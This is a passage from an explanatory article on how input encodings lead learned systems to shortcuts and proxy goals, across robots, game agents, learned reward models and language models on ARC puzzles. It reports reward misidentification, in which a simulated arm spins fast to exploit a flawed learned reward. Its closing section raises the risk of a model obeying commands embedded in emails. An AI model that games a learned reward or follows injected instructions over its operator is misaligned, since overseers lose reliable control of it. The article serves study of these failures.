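Removing the speed input would leave the network unable to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. Codevilla and colleagues instead kept speed as an input and also trained the image-processing layers to predict it from the picture. This encouraged the network to extract visual cues that go with speed, such as free road or the state of a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some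 cars still got stuck. The researchers found that the success rate could change by up to 42% between training runs with different seeds, so chance may account for the smaller gains.

A model can sometimes infer a variable that was left out of its observations. For example, a network that sees several recent frames can work out its previous action from them and then repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and proposes a remedy that requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading variable.

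According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), a paper on robot control, the only general solution is to keep asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets itself into, which takes a lot of expert effort. Each of the other fixes was made for one version of the problem, and nobody has shown that any of them works on another. The paper also notes that the diagnosis is disputed. Some earlier work blamed covariate shift, in which the learner's own mistakes lead it into situations the expert rarely met. The brake-light example fits both diagnoses, because if the car fails to brake, it soon has a pedestrian close ahead and the brake light still off, a combination that hardly occurs in the recordings.

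### Robots without position readings

Networks that control robot arms usually receive the arm's joint angles or gripper position as input, known as proprioceptive state. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed this input from networks that learned by imitating human operators, so the robots had to rely on cameras. Removing it raised average success from 0% to 85% in tests where the researchers changed the table's height, and from 6% to 64% in tests where they moved objects or robot arms horizontally.

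A network that receives position readings can memorize a trajectory. In the pen task, where the robot had to put a pen into a holder, every demonstration used a table 80 cm high. If the gripper always closes at about 80 cm, "close at 80 cm" fits the demonstrations as well as "close around the pen", and it requires only one number instead of a picture. The network can learn the rest of the movement the same way, using each gripper position as the cue for the next step. A robot trained this way closes its gripper 8 cm above the pen on a 72 cm table, and hits the table before closing its gripper on a 90 cm one.

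With position readings, the robot failed all 60 trials at those two heights. When the researchers shifted the readings by the change in table height, the robot succeeded in all 60. This is the clearest evidence in the study, because correcting the readings alone restored the behaviour. The robot still had the skill but was aiming for the wrong place, so the failure is closer to a proxy goal than to a loss of competence.

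The improvement depended on two conditions besides removing the readings. The network's output had to be a relative movement of the gripper, such as "3 cm down", and the cameras had to show everything relevant to the task. For this the researchers mounted two wide-angle cameras on the wrist where the hardware allowed it. Their results for the pen task help to separate the three changes:

| Position readings | Actions | Cameras | New heights | New horizontal positions |
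|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Relative | Overhead, two wide-angle on wrist | 0% | 0% |
| No | Relative | Overhead only | 22% | 13% |
| No | Relative | Overhead, one ordinary on wrist | 87% | 27% |
| No | Relative | Overhead, two wide-angle on wrist | 98% | 58% |
| No | Relative | Two wide-angle on wrist | 100% | 100% |
| No | Absolute | Overhead, two wide-angle on wrist | 0% | 0% |

Removing the network's position readings alone explains most of the gain at new heights. With one ordinary wrist camera throughout, success rose from zero to 87% (78% in another set of trials). At new horizontal positions, success without the readings reached only 27% with the ordinary camera, and wide-angle cameras roughly doubled that. But the wide-angle cameras brought no improvement while the network still had its position readings, so it makes little sense to divide the gain between the two changes.

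Two harder tasks, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, used ordinary wrist cameras both before and after the removal. Success at new horizontal positions rose from 18% to 83% for the shirt and from 12% to 78% for the bottle. The removal also helped two other network designs, whose success rates in the pen task rose from at most 8% to between 52% and 93%.

The encoding of the actions mattered as much as the encoding of the observations. A network with absolute actions has to output a location in the room, and if it trained at a single table, it has learned only locations around that table. Networks that output relative changes in joint angles also scored zero, because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on how the arm is bent.

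The overhead camera hurt performance for a similar reason to the position readings. Its viewpoint is fixed, so objects appear in a different part of its image when the table changes. On a table 100 cm high, the robot always failed with the overhead camera and always succeeded without it.

Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping the position readings and improving the training. Adding random errors of up to 5 cm to the height readings raised success at new heights to 63%, presumably because the readings became a less precise cue. Collecting demonstrations at ten table heights between 75 and 84 cm raised it only to 12%. The test heights of 72 and 90 cm were outside that range, so this result does not show that varied data would fail if it covered the test heights. The robots without position readings also had weaknesses. They could need more training when moved to a place with a different background,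 and a two-armed robot sometimes moved the arm it wasn't using.

### Absolute and agent-centred coordinates

Shifting the robot's readings amounted to measuring height from the table instead of the floor. In a 5×5 grid, the choice of where to measure position from can also determine which of two goals an agent adopts. Suppose the object is always in the top right cell, (5, 5), during training, and the agent starts in a random cell. "Go to cell (5, 5)" and "go to the object" then require the same moves in every training episode, and differ only if someone moves the object.

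It is enough to follow the columns. Let a linear controller calculate how many columns to move as

w₁x + w₂o + b

where x is the agent's column, o is the object's column and b is a constant that the controller also learns. In training, o is always 5 and the right answer is always 5 − x, so any solution has w₁ = −1 and 5w₂ + b = 5. A controller with w₂ = 1 and b = 0 follows the object, while one with w₂ = 0 and b = 5 goes to column 5. Gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest set of weights, as in the two-cue example, and this depends on how the designer encodes the object's column:

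| Encoding of the object's column | Value in training | Where the agent stops if the object moves to column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column number | 5 | Column 2.1 |
| Column number divided by 10 | 0.5 | Column 4.4 |
| Column number minus its training mean | 0 | Column 5 |
| Columns between agent and object | Varies | Column 2 |

The first three encodings contain the same information. Subtracting the mean turns the object's column into a constant zero, so the controller never learns to use it and goes to the old location.

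With agent-centred coordinates, the controller receives only the difference o − x. An agent at (1, 1) with the object at (4, 4) then has the same input as an agent at (2, 2) with the object at (5, 5), so the controller can't learn to prefer one cell over another. But the object was never to the left of the agent or below it in training, so a more flexible network could still learn a different proxy goal, such as "go up and right", much like the CoinRun agents that kept moving right.

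In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a simple game in which the player starts in the centre and has to fetch a key and reach a door. Both were always on the left in training and always on the right in testing. The agents won almost no test levels because they had learned to go left. The researchers then centred the view on the player, rotated it so that the player always faced up, and cropped it. This should have made "left" meaningless, but the agents still went left because the picture of the player rotated with the view, and they used its pixels to work out which way they were facing. To remove this cue, the researchers had to replace the player with a plain square and randomize its starting direction. They report that agents with the transformed views did better on new levels across several games.

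Other evidence favours agent-centred views, though it does not always isolate the effect of the coordinates. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, taught agents to pick up ten kinds of object and to put three of them on a bed, then told the agents to put the other seven there. Agents that saw a whole 9×9 grid from a fixed viewpoint succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 60% for agents that saw a 5×5 window centred on themselves and 63% for agents with a first-person view of a 3D room. The centred window also showed less of the grid, so either the centring or the cropping could explain the improvement. Each group had only five agents.

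Trained vision-language models also seem to use agent-centred information more easily. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) reports that a model scored 41.4 on a spatial reasoning test with a map drawn from a fixed viewpoint, 45.5 with an agent-centred map and 52.2 with both. The model received no further training, so the scores measure how well it could use each encoding, not which goal it would learn from them.

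People can prefer a fixed view. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) gave agents in a coin-collecting game a view centred on themselves, because such views help agents generalize, but gave human players a fixed view because players in a pilot test found the moving one confusing. A designer who watches a game from a fixed viewpoint may therefore overlook a cue that is obvious in the agent's input.

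### Lists of objects in place of pixels

Some agents receive a list of objects with their positions and other properties instead of an image. The list makes objects easy to tell apart and lets a designer delete an entry. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used such a list to find a shortcut in Pong that earlier researchers had missed (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

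The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's and largely ignore the ball. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this because they had converted their agent into a readable decision tree, which chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles. Flickering in how the game draws the ball may have made the opponent's paddle the more dependable cue.

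The researchers then hid the opponent while it kept playing. Agents using pixels and those using the full object list both fell to about the level of random play. Performance also dropped in a cue-conflict version, where the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after it returned the ball. Heat maps of the pixel-based agents' inputs had marked the ball and both paddles as important, so they had not revealed the problem.

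Converting pixels to objects therefore did not prevent the shortcut, but deleting the opponent from the object list did. The resulting agents could play both the normal game and the version with a hidden opponent. Delfosse and colleagues observed that agents also did not depend on the opponent when it stayed in the list but they received extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball.

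An object list helps more when it omits the misleading cue. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered versions of 15 Atari games. Most of these versions were easier than the originals, and people improved in 13 of the games. Colour changes barely affected the object-based agents. Changes to how the game worked still caused large drops in their performance, though generally smaller ones than for a comparable pixel-based agent.

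Part of the remaining weakness may come from the coordinates in the lists. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most object lists use fixed screen coordinates, so an agent has to learn the same response again at every location. They instead described each object relative to an anchor, usually the player:

relative position = object's position − anchor's position

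They treated velocities in the same way and left the network unchanged. On 13 Atari games, a transformer's score rose from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A simpler network's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77, and an agent that used pixels scored 0.69. In altered versions of the games, the transformer lost 30% of its score with absolute coordinates and 4% with relative ones.

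This change is close to a pure re-encoding. It discards the anchor's position, but in many of the games that position can be recovered from objects that never move. If a wall is always at column 0 and the list places it at −4, the player must be at column 4. The large difference in results therefore probably comes from the form of the information. This difference is weaker evidence about goals, because agents that play badly after the scene shifts may simply have lost their skill. The choice of anchor also mattered. For table football, Derstroff and colleagues used the ball because the agent controls eleven players.

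### Misleading variables in learned rewards

The closest case to learning a wrong goal arises when the reward itself comes from a trained network. In preference-based reward learning, people or a program compare pairs of recorded behaviours, and a reward model learns to score each behaviour so that the scores predict the choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers behaviour B to behaviour A is

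P(B preferred) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r adds up the model's reward over all the steps of a behaviour. A second network then learns to act so as to collect as much of this learned reward as possible.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tests a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons on a simulated two-joint arm, like the one in Gymnasium. The true reward depended only on the distance from the arm's tip to a target and on how much force the arm used, but the reward model also received the joint angles and speeds. After 52,326 comparisons, it predicted the preferred behaviour correctly in 96.6% of test pairs. But the arm trained on its scores folded up and spun very fast, and it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

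The reward model gave the spinning arm a much higher score than the successful one, 45.0 against 3.4, so the arm had learned exactly what the model rewarded. In the recordings, higher joint speeds went slightly with higher reward, and the model had picked up this weak correlation. Suppose it learned

reward = −distance + 0.01 × speed

and that distances are at most 0.4 and recorded speeds at most 10. The speed term is then never more than 0.1, so it seldom changes which of two recordings gets the higher score. An arm that spins at a speed of 100 earns 1.0 from it at every step, more than enough to outweigh any distance from the target. The error has little effect on the test pairs and becomes decisive once an agent starts to maximize the score.

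Removing the irrelevant variables greatly improved the arm's performance, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes this kind of failure as causal confusion in reward learning and connects it to goal misgeneralization. Unlike in the yellow-line maze, where the reward was correct and the agent misgeneralized, here the reward model misgeneralized and the agent competently pursued the learned reward.

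Removing variables didn't help in a task where a robot fed a patient with a spoon, because the misleading variable was relevant. The reward model received the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned that a lower value was always better, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Replacing the signed difference with the distance, which is the same on both sides, might have prevented this error.

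In a third task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The reward model had all the information required to tell whether the robot had scratched the itch, but the robot succeeded only about 1% of the time. Larger models, more data and the removal of irrelevant variables did not solve the problem. Performance improved much more when Tien and colleagues added a variable that directly indicated a successful scratch.

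### When another task needs the variable

A designer who removes a variable assumes that it will not matter later. Colour is useless in Pong, but as Delfosse and colleagues point out, an agent needs it in Ms. Pac-Man to distinguish vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones. A cropped view can hide a distant key that the agent needs. A robot without position readings would have trouble holding a tool exactly 1.2 metres above the floor. This problem is most serious for agents that do many tasks, because a variable that misleads an agent in one task may be essential in another.

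Several of the experiments avoided this drawback by keeping the variable and changing its form or its influence. With the same ordinary camera, the robot succeeded in all 60 trials when its height was measured from the table, compared with 47 when the height was removed, although someone had to know how high the table was. Codevilla and colleagues kept the car's speed as an input and trained the network in a way that encouraged it to use the view of the road as well. These remedies still require the designer to know which variable is causing the problem.

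Designers can also remove a variable from only one part of the system. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth without keeping the food on it. But a robot trained on the true reward, which took the food into account, succeeded 99% of the time without that information in its own input.

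## How numbers and grids are turned into tokens

A robot succeeded when Zhao and colleagues measured its height from the table instead of the floor, because it received the same quantity in a more useful form. People also choose the form in which language models receive numbers. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its rules determine which digits are grouped together.

In experiments on how numbers and grids are turned into tokens, models solve puzzles or do arithmetic. The results show which cues a model uses to find an answer, not which goals it pursues. Applying these results to goals requires the same kind of assumptions as applying results from image classifiers.

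### One number, two splits

Suppose a tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It can cut 1234567 into groups of three from the left or from the right:

- from the left: 123 | 456 | 7
- from the right: 1 | 234 | 567

Both versions contain the same digits in the same order, so switching between them is a re-encoding.

Cutting numbers from the right makes addition easier, because the last token always counts ones and the token before it always counts thousands. To add 1234567 (1 | 234 | 567) and 89012 (89 | 012), a model can add the matching tokens: 567 + 012 is 579, 234 + 89 is 323, and the 1 stays as it is, which gives 1323579. Cutting from the left produces 123 | 456 | 7 and 890 | 12. The model then has to regroup the digits before it can add them, because 890 counts hundreds while 123 and 456 count ten-thousands and tens.

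Cutting from the left is better for tasks that depend on how a number begins, such as recognizing a telephone code. The numbers 1234567 and 12345678 share their first two tokens when cut from the left, but none when cut from the right.

The size of the groups matters too. A model that memorized the sum of every pair of tokens would need 100 entries for single digits and a million for three-digit tokens, but using single digits makes the sequence three times as long. With larger groups, the model also has to learn from its training text that the token for 567 begins with a 5, because the token's ID doesn't indicate which digits it contains.

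Different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. For example, "unlockable" could be "un", "lock" and "able", or "unlock" and "able". *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes how a model that has to replace a word sometimes outputs different tokens that spell the original word. The paper calls this a phantom edit.

### Coloured grids written as digits

The clearest evidence about encoding in language models comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule transforms the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require no language or specialized knowledge, only basic concepts such as objects and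 counting, which children acquire very early.

People see the puzzles as pictures, while language models usually receive a table of digits, in which 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on up to 9 for brown. Each colour has its own digit, so no information is lost. But digits have properties that colours lack: 7 is larger than 3, and 4 is even. The puzzles' designers meant the digits to be arbitrary names, but a language model has learned from its training text that they are numbers.

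Writing a grid as text also changes which cells are close together. In a grid 30 cells wide with one token per cell, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next token, but the cell below it is 30 tokens later. A horizontal line becomes a run of identical tokens, while the tokens of a vertical line are spaced 30 apart.

A list of cells can also make objects hard to identify. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares nine ways of presenting screens from ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small interactive games on 64×64 grids. A text listing the value of every cell scored 3 out of 28 against an answer key written in advance. A description that included a guess at each object's role in the game and an easy way to check it scored 20, and adding computed relations between objects raised this to 25. The best description used about 370 tokens per screen, compared with roughly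 3,500 for a full grid with tables of its parts. The better descriptions also added information, because another program had already interpreted much of the screen. The results therefore show that the plain list was hard to use, but not how much of the difficulty came from its form.

### Rules based on the colour codes

A model can solve an ARC puzzle with a rule the puzzle's designers never considered. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles organized around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They gave 480 tasks to three models trained to reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state the rule behind it in words.

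The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captured the concept the puzzle was designed to test. An unintended rule fit the examples but relied on something else. An incorrect rule didn't fit the examples.

One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude's rule was the intended one. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, "then by their color value in ascending order as a tie-breaker", and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

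In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to sort the least frequent values and return the second smallest, and this time the unintended rule gave the right answer. The two rules agree on a row such as 2, 5, 8, where the middle value is also the second smallest. They disagree on 5, 2, 8, so that row would be a cue-conflict test.

Such coincidences are common because each puzzle has so few examples. Suppose a puzzle always changes one of two colours, and each example uses a new pair of colours chosen at random. With two examples, there is an even chance that the changed colour has either the larger code both times or the smaller code both times. With three, the chance is still one in four. Beger and colleagues found a case in o3's answers. The puzzle involved an out-of-place object whose colour happened to have the larger code in both examples,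 and o3's rule referred to the "largest non-zero colour".

The table gives the results for text input when the models could also run Python code. The last four columns show how the researchers classified the rules behind correct grids:

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
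| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%. In the unlikely case that all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The comparison covers only correct answers because the human data came from an earlier study that didn't collect rules for wrong ones.

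People also saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if given tables of digits. Beger and colleagues accept this but argue that the comparison still matters, because others have taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of the digits. Some unintended rules used the order of the colour codes or whether they were odd or even, but others used the density of a shape or the colours of neighbouring cells. The researchers give examples of each type but don't count them.

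Unintended rules made o3 less accurate. The study's percentages imply that o3's output grid was correct about 96% of the time when it used the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it used an unintended one. The two kinds of rule often gave different answers on the test grids, although nobody had designed the grids to distinguish them.

A model's stated rule might not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, which is reassuring, but the model could still have made up the rule afterwards to fit its answer. The researchers also ran 48 of the tasks three times. The classification of a model's rule stayed the same across all three runs in only about 55% of cases, although the overall proportions changed little.

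A larger set of puzzles better tests whether a model has found a general rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The highest average accuracy among the models they tested was 63%, but even the best model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of tasks. A model with an independent 63% chance of solving each grid would solve all ten in about 1% of tasks. The tested models therefore seem to have found a dependable rule for some tasks, and in others to have relied on something less general or made frequent mistakes.

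Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that tasks clustered by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. Models can evidently form abstractions from text input, though these matched the required operations better than the concepts the benchmark was built around.

### Pictures in place of digits

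In Beger and colleagues' experiment, replacing text with pictures, one possible way to stop models using the colour codes, made the models much less accurate. Without Python, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% with text to 5.6% with pictures, Claude's from 60.2% to 5.2% and Gemini's from 66.0% to 4.2%. With Python, which can analyse an image, o3 reached 29.2% with pictures, but the other two stayed below 7%.

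Many of these failures came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong. Of the answers the researchers could assess, 49% of those from o3 with Python and 77% of those from Gemini contained a visual error. The models often found the right rule but failed to apply it. With pictures, o3 stated an intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced a correct grid in only 29.2%. Scores can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

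Giving o3 the grids as pictures instead of text barely reduced the share of its correct answers that used unintended rules, from 20.9% to 19.3%. This suggests that many of the shortcuts didn't depend on receiving the grid as digits. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the picture prompt invited the models to answer in colour codes and included an example, so they could still think of the colours as numbers. Pictures also made the puzzles harder to read, so the ones o3 solved were probably easier on average than those it solved with text.

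### Swapping the digits for symbols

A re-encoding of the text is a more direct test, because it keeps the grid in the same form and changes only the names of the colours. The October 2026 revision of Beger and colleagues' paper reports a preliminary experiment of this kind. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, 2 with an ampersand and so on, then gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same prompt as before. They ran each version twice on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2:

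| Benchmark | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Averaged over the two runs, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is about a third of the original score. Repeated runs with the same encoding differed by no more than 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each puzzle contained the same information, so the form of the input must have made the difference.

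It is less clear why the form mattered. GPT-5.2 may have used numerical shortcuts, which don't work when the colours have no numerical order. This could explain part of the drop, but probably not all. On ConceptARC, o3 got about 16% of all grids right with unintended rules, which is roughly the size of the drop on ARC-AGI-1, but many of those rules did not involve numbers. A model that loses one shortcut can also sometimes find another rule.

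Familiarity with the usual format is another possible cause. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a puzzle, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, so the model must have learned the standard colour code during training. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles, and that other leading models have probably had similar exposure. A model trained on many digit grids could easily be worse at grids of punctuation marks, even if it never treats the digits as numbers. Beger and colleagues favour this explanation but think numerical shortcuts may also contribute.

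The symbols may also be harder to process. In computer code, a hash sign often begins a comment and a slash often separates the parts of a file path. If the cells are written without spaces between them, a tokenizer may merge two hash signs into one token, so tokens no longer correspond to individual cells. The model would then have more trouble reading the grid and writing its answer, whatever rule it had found.

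Changing names doesn't always make GPT-5.2 do worse. *INDUCTION* (2026) reports a small test that replaced names such as P and Q with invented words such as "Foo" and "Bar" in 30 logic problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3's fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. Each change amounts to two problems, so neither means much. The original names were also arbitrary letters, with no numerical order to exploit and no standard colour code to remember, so the result is compatible with all three explanations of the drop on ARC.

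Two more encodings would help distinguish these explanations. The first would shuffle the digits, so that 3 might stand for blue and 7 for black. This would keep the tokens and their numerical properties but break the familiar colour code, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relied on that code. The second would replace the digits with ten common, unrelated single-token words. Higher accuracy than with punctuation marks would mean that the marks themselves were part of the problem. Lower accuracy than with shuffled digits would mean that the model probably depended on numerical properties or on its general experience with digit grids.

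Such a comparison would need many runs. *PotARCin* reports that GPT-5.4, a newer model, solved 185 ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of them in both. Someone who compared one run with digits and one with symbols would therefore find dozens of tasks where the result seemed to depend on the encoding but had changed by chance.

Current models score far higher than GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks, but it is not known whether they still do worse with symbols than with digits. Testing this again would require difficult puzzles, because a model that solves nearly every puzzle with digits may be able to handle the added difficulty of symbols without scoring lower.

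### Shuffling the colour codes in training

Researchers who train small networks specifically for ARC counter dependence on the digits by showing the network many copies of each puzzle with the colour codes shuffled at random. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, made 1,000 copies of each puzzle this way, also rotating and reflecting the grids. When the trained network solves a shuffled puzzle, a program reverses the changes to recover the answer in the original colours. Their network has 13.6 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and solved 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks when allowed two attempts.

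Shuffling the codes makes their numerical order useless as a cue. If a puzzle requires keeping the upper of two shapes, and the upper shape has code 7 while the lower one has code 3, then "keep the upper shape" and "keep the shape with the larger code" both work. After a random shuffle, the second rule works only half the time, because the upper shape is as likely to have the smaller code as the larger one. Across 1,000 shuffled copies, its success rate will usually be within about 3 percentage points of 50%.

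In the two-cue model, when one cue is always right, the best solution gives no weight to an unreliable cue, however much that cue is amplified. Shuffling turns both the order of the codes and their parity (odd or even) into unreliable cues of this kind.

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which applies this approach to language models, states the requirement as an equation:

P(s | p) = P(φ(s) | φ(p))

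If a puzzle and a solution are changed in the same way, such as by giving both a new set of colour codes, the network should assign the solution exactly the same probability as before. Training on shuffled copies pushes the network towards this equality but does not guarantee it.

Training on puzzles with relabelled digits did not teach the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network for puzzles such as Sudoku and ARC, to ignore the labels completely. Sudoku digits are arbitrary names, since swapping every 3 with every 7 leaves a valid puzzle. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that relabelling the digits at test time still changed the network's answers. Using as few as nine relabelled versions of each puzzle improved its accuracy by 18.2%, which would not have happened if the network had ignored the labels.

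Many ARC solvers take advantage of this by voting. In *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) ran their network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and chose the most common answer. A mistake caused by one set of colour codes is unlikely to recur with most others, while an answer based on the intended rule should stay the same.

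Another option is to build the symmetry into the network. A network f is equivariant to colour changes if

f(π(x)) = π(f(x))

for every reshuffling π of the colours, meaning that recolouring the puzzle recolours the answer and does nothing else. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, achieved this with a different input encoding. Earlier solvers had learned a separate list of numbers for each symbol, which left room to treat 3 and 7 differently. The new network uses the same list for all symbols and keeps track of them in separate layers, one for each symbol. Every layer passes through the same weights, so renaming the symbols only changes the order of the layers. After training only on 9×9 Sudoku, the network could also solve some 16×16 and 25×25 puzzles, because a new symbol simply adds a layer.

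Built-in symmetry is especially useful when training data are scarce. *Scone* (2026) reports Sudoku tests of a network designed for colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours. With 100 training puzzles, the network solved 49% of the test puzzles, compared with 2% for a version without the symmetry. Training on shuffled copies narrowed the gap, which remained substantial even with the largest training set. Another result suggests that large datasets can make up for a missing symmetry. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network reached 98.4% on a different set of Sudoku puzzles after training on the full collection without shuffled copies.

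Removing a misleading cue does not teach a network the right rule. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction and describes colour shuffling as a way to teach indifference to particular tokens. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 improved notably when the researchers also trained on newly generated puzzle examples, which provided more information about the rules.

A network that is equivariant to colour changes can't use the identity of a colour even where it would help, as in the many ARC puzzles where 0 is the background. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) accepts this limitation on the grounds that a puzzle is just as likely to appear in any combination of colours. Its network is also equivariant to rotations and reflections, and has only 76,000 parameters. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without training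 on any other puzzles.

A general-purpose language model can't treat digits as interchangeable, because 7 and 3 mean different things in most of the text it processes. Its designers could shuffle the digits used as codes in grid puzzles and leave other numbers unchanged, but this would work only if the model could distinguish the two uses.

### Grouping and order in arithmetic

In arithmetic, digits represent actual quantities, and their encoding affects how easily a model can find a method that works. In 2024, Singh and Strouse tested how digit grouping affects GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizers split long numbers from the left into groups of up to three digits. Writing a number with commas, as in 1,234,567, forces the groups to start from the right. Both models were much better at addition with commas. Their errors without commas followed regular patterns, which suggests that they were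 applying a systematic method to badly aligned groups rather than guessing. The gap was smaller for larger models, so a capable model can partly overcome an awkward encoding.

The order of the digits matters because a language model writes its answer one token at a time. In 487 + 356 = 843, with one token per digit, the model has to write the 8 first, but 4 + 3 is only 7, and the extra 1 is carried from the middle column. In a longer sum, the first digit of the answer can depend on every column. Written backwards, the problem is 784 + 653 = 348. The model now starts with 7 + 6 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1. At every step it needs only one digit from each number and one carry.

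Reversing the digits therefore makes a general method much shorter to describe for a system that writes in this order. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues conjectured more generally that transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those they trained on when a short program can solve the task at every length. How short a program is depends on the language it is written in, and the conjecture uses a restricted language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Addition has a simpler program in this language when the digits are reversed.

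A model may also treat a number partly as a string of characters. As a string, 100 is closer to 900, which differs by one digit, than to 99, which shares none of its digits. In 2025, Marjieh and colleagues asked language models to judge how similar pairs of whole numbers were. A combination of numerical distance and the number of character edits needed to turn one number into the other explained the answers well. Telling the models to treat the digits as numbers reduced the influence of spelling but did not remove it. Similar spelling is a misleading cue for comparing prices, though a natural one for telephone numbers.

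The encoding is only one influence on the method a network learns. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained networks to recover the missing plus, minus, times and divide signs in arithmetic problems, given the digits and the final result as tokens. In one set of runs, they kept the tokens, training data, network and random seed the same, and changed only how far back through the network's repeated calculations each training signal reached. One setting gave 99.6% accuracy on results within the range seen in training but 17.9% on larger results. Another gave 96.3% within the range and 71.2% on larger results.

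## How a prompt marks instructions and data

A language model that handles someone's email may receive its operator's instructions, the user's request and a dozen messages from strangers, all as one sequence of tokens. The designer wants it to treat each passage according to who wrote it. It should obey the operator, obey the user within the operator's limits, and treat the emails as material to work on, even if they contain commands. But a model could also do well in training with a proxy goal, such as obeying whatever comes first or whatever looks like a typical instruction, because the operator's text usually does both.

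### Role tags

Chat software uses role tags to mark who wrote each passage. In Meta's Llama 3 format, a message starts with a header, which is a role name such as "system" (for the operator) or "user" between two markers. Another marker ends the message. Other model families use different markers for the same roles, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents.

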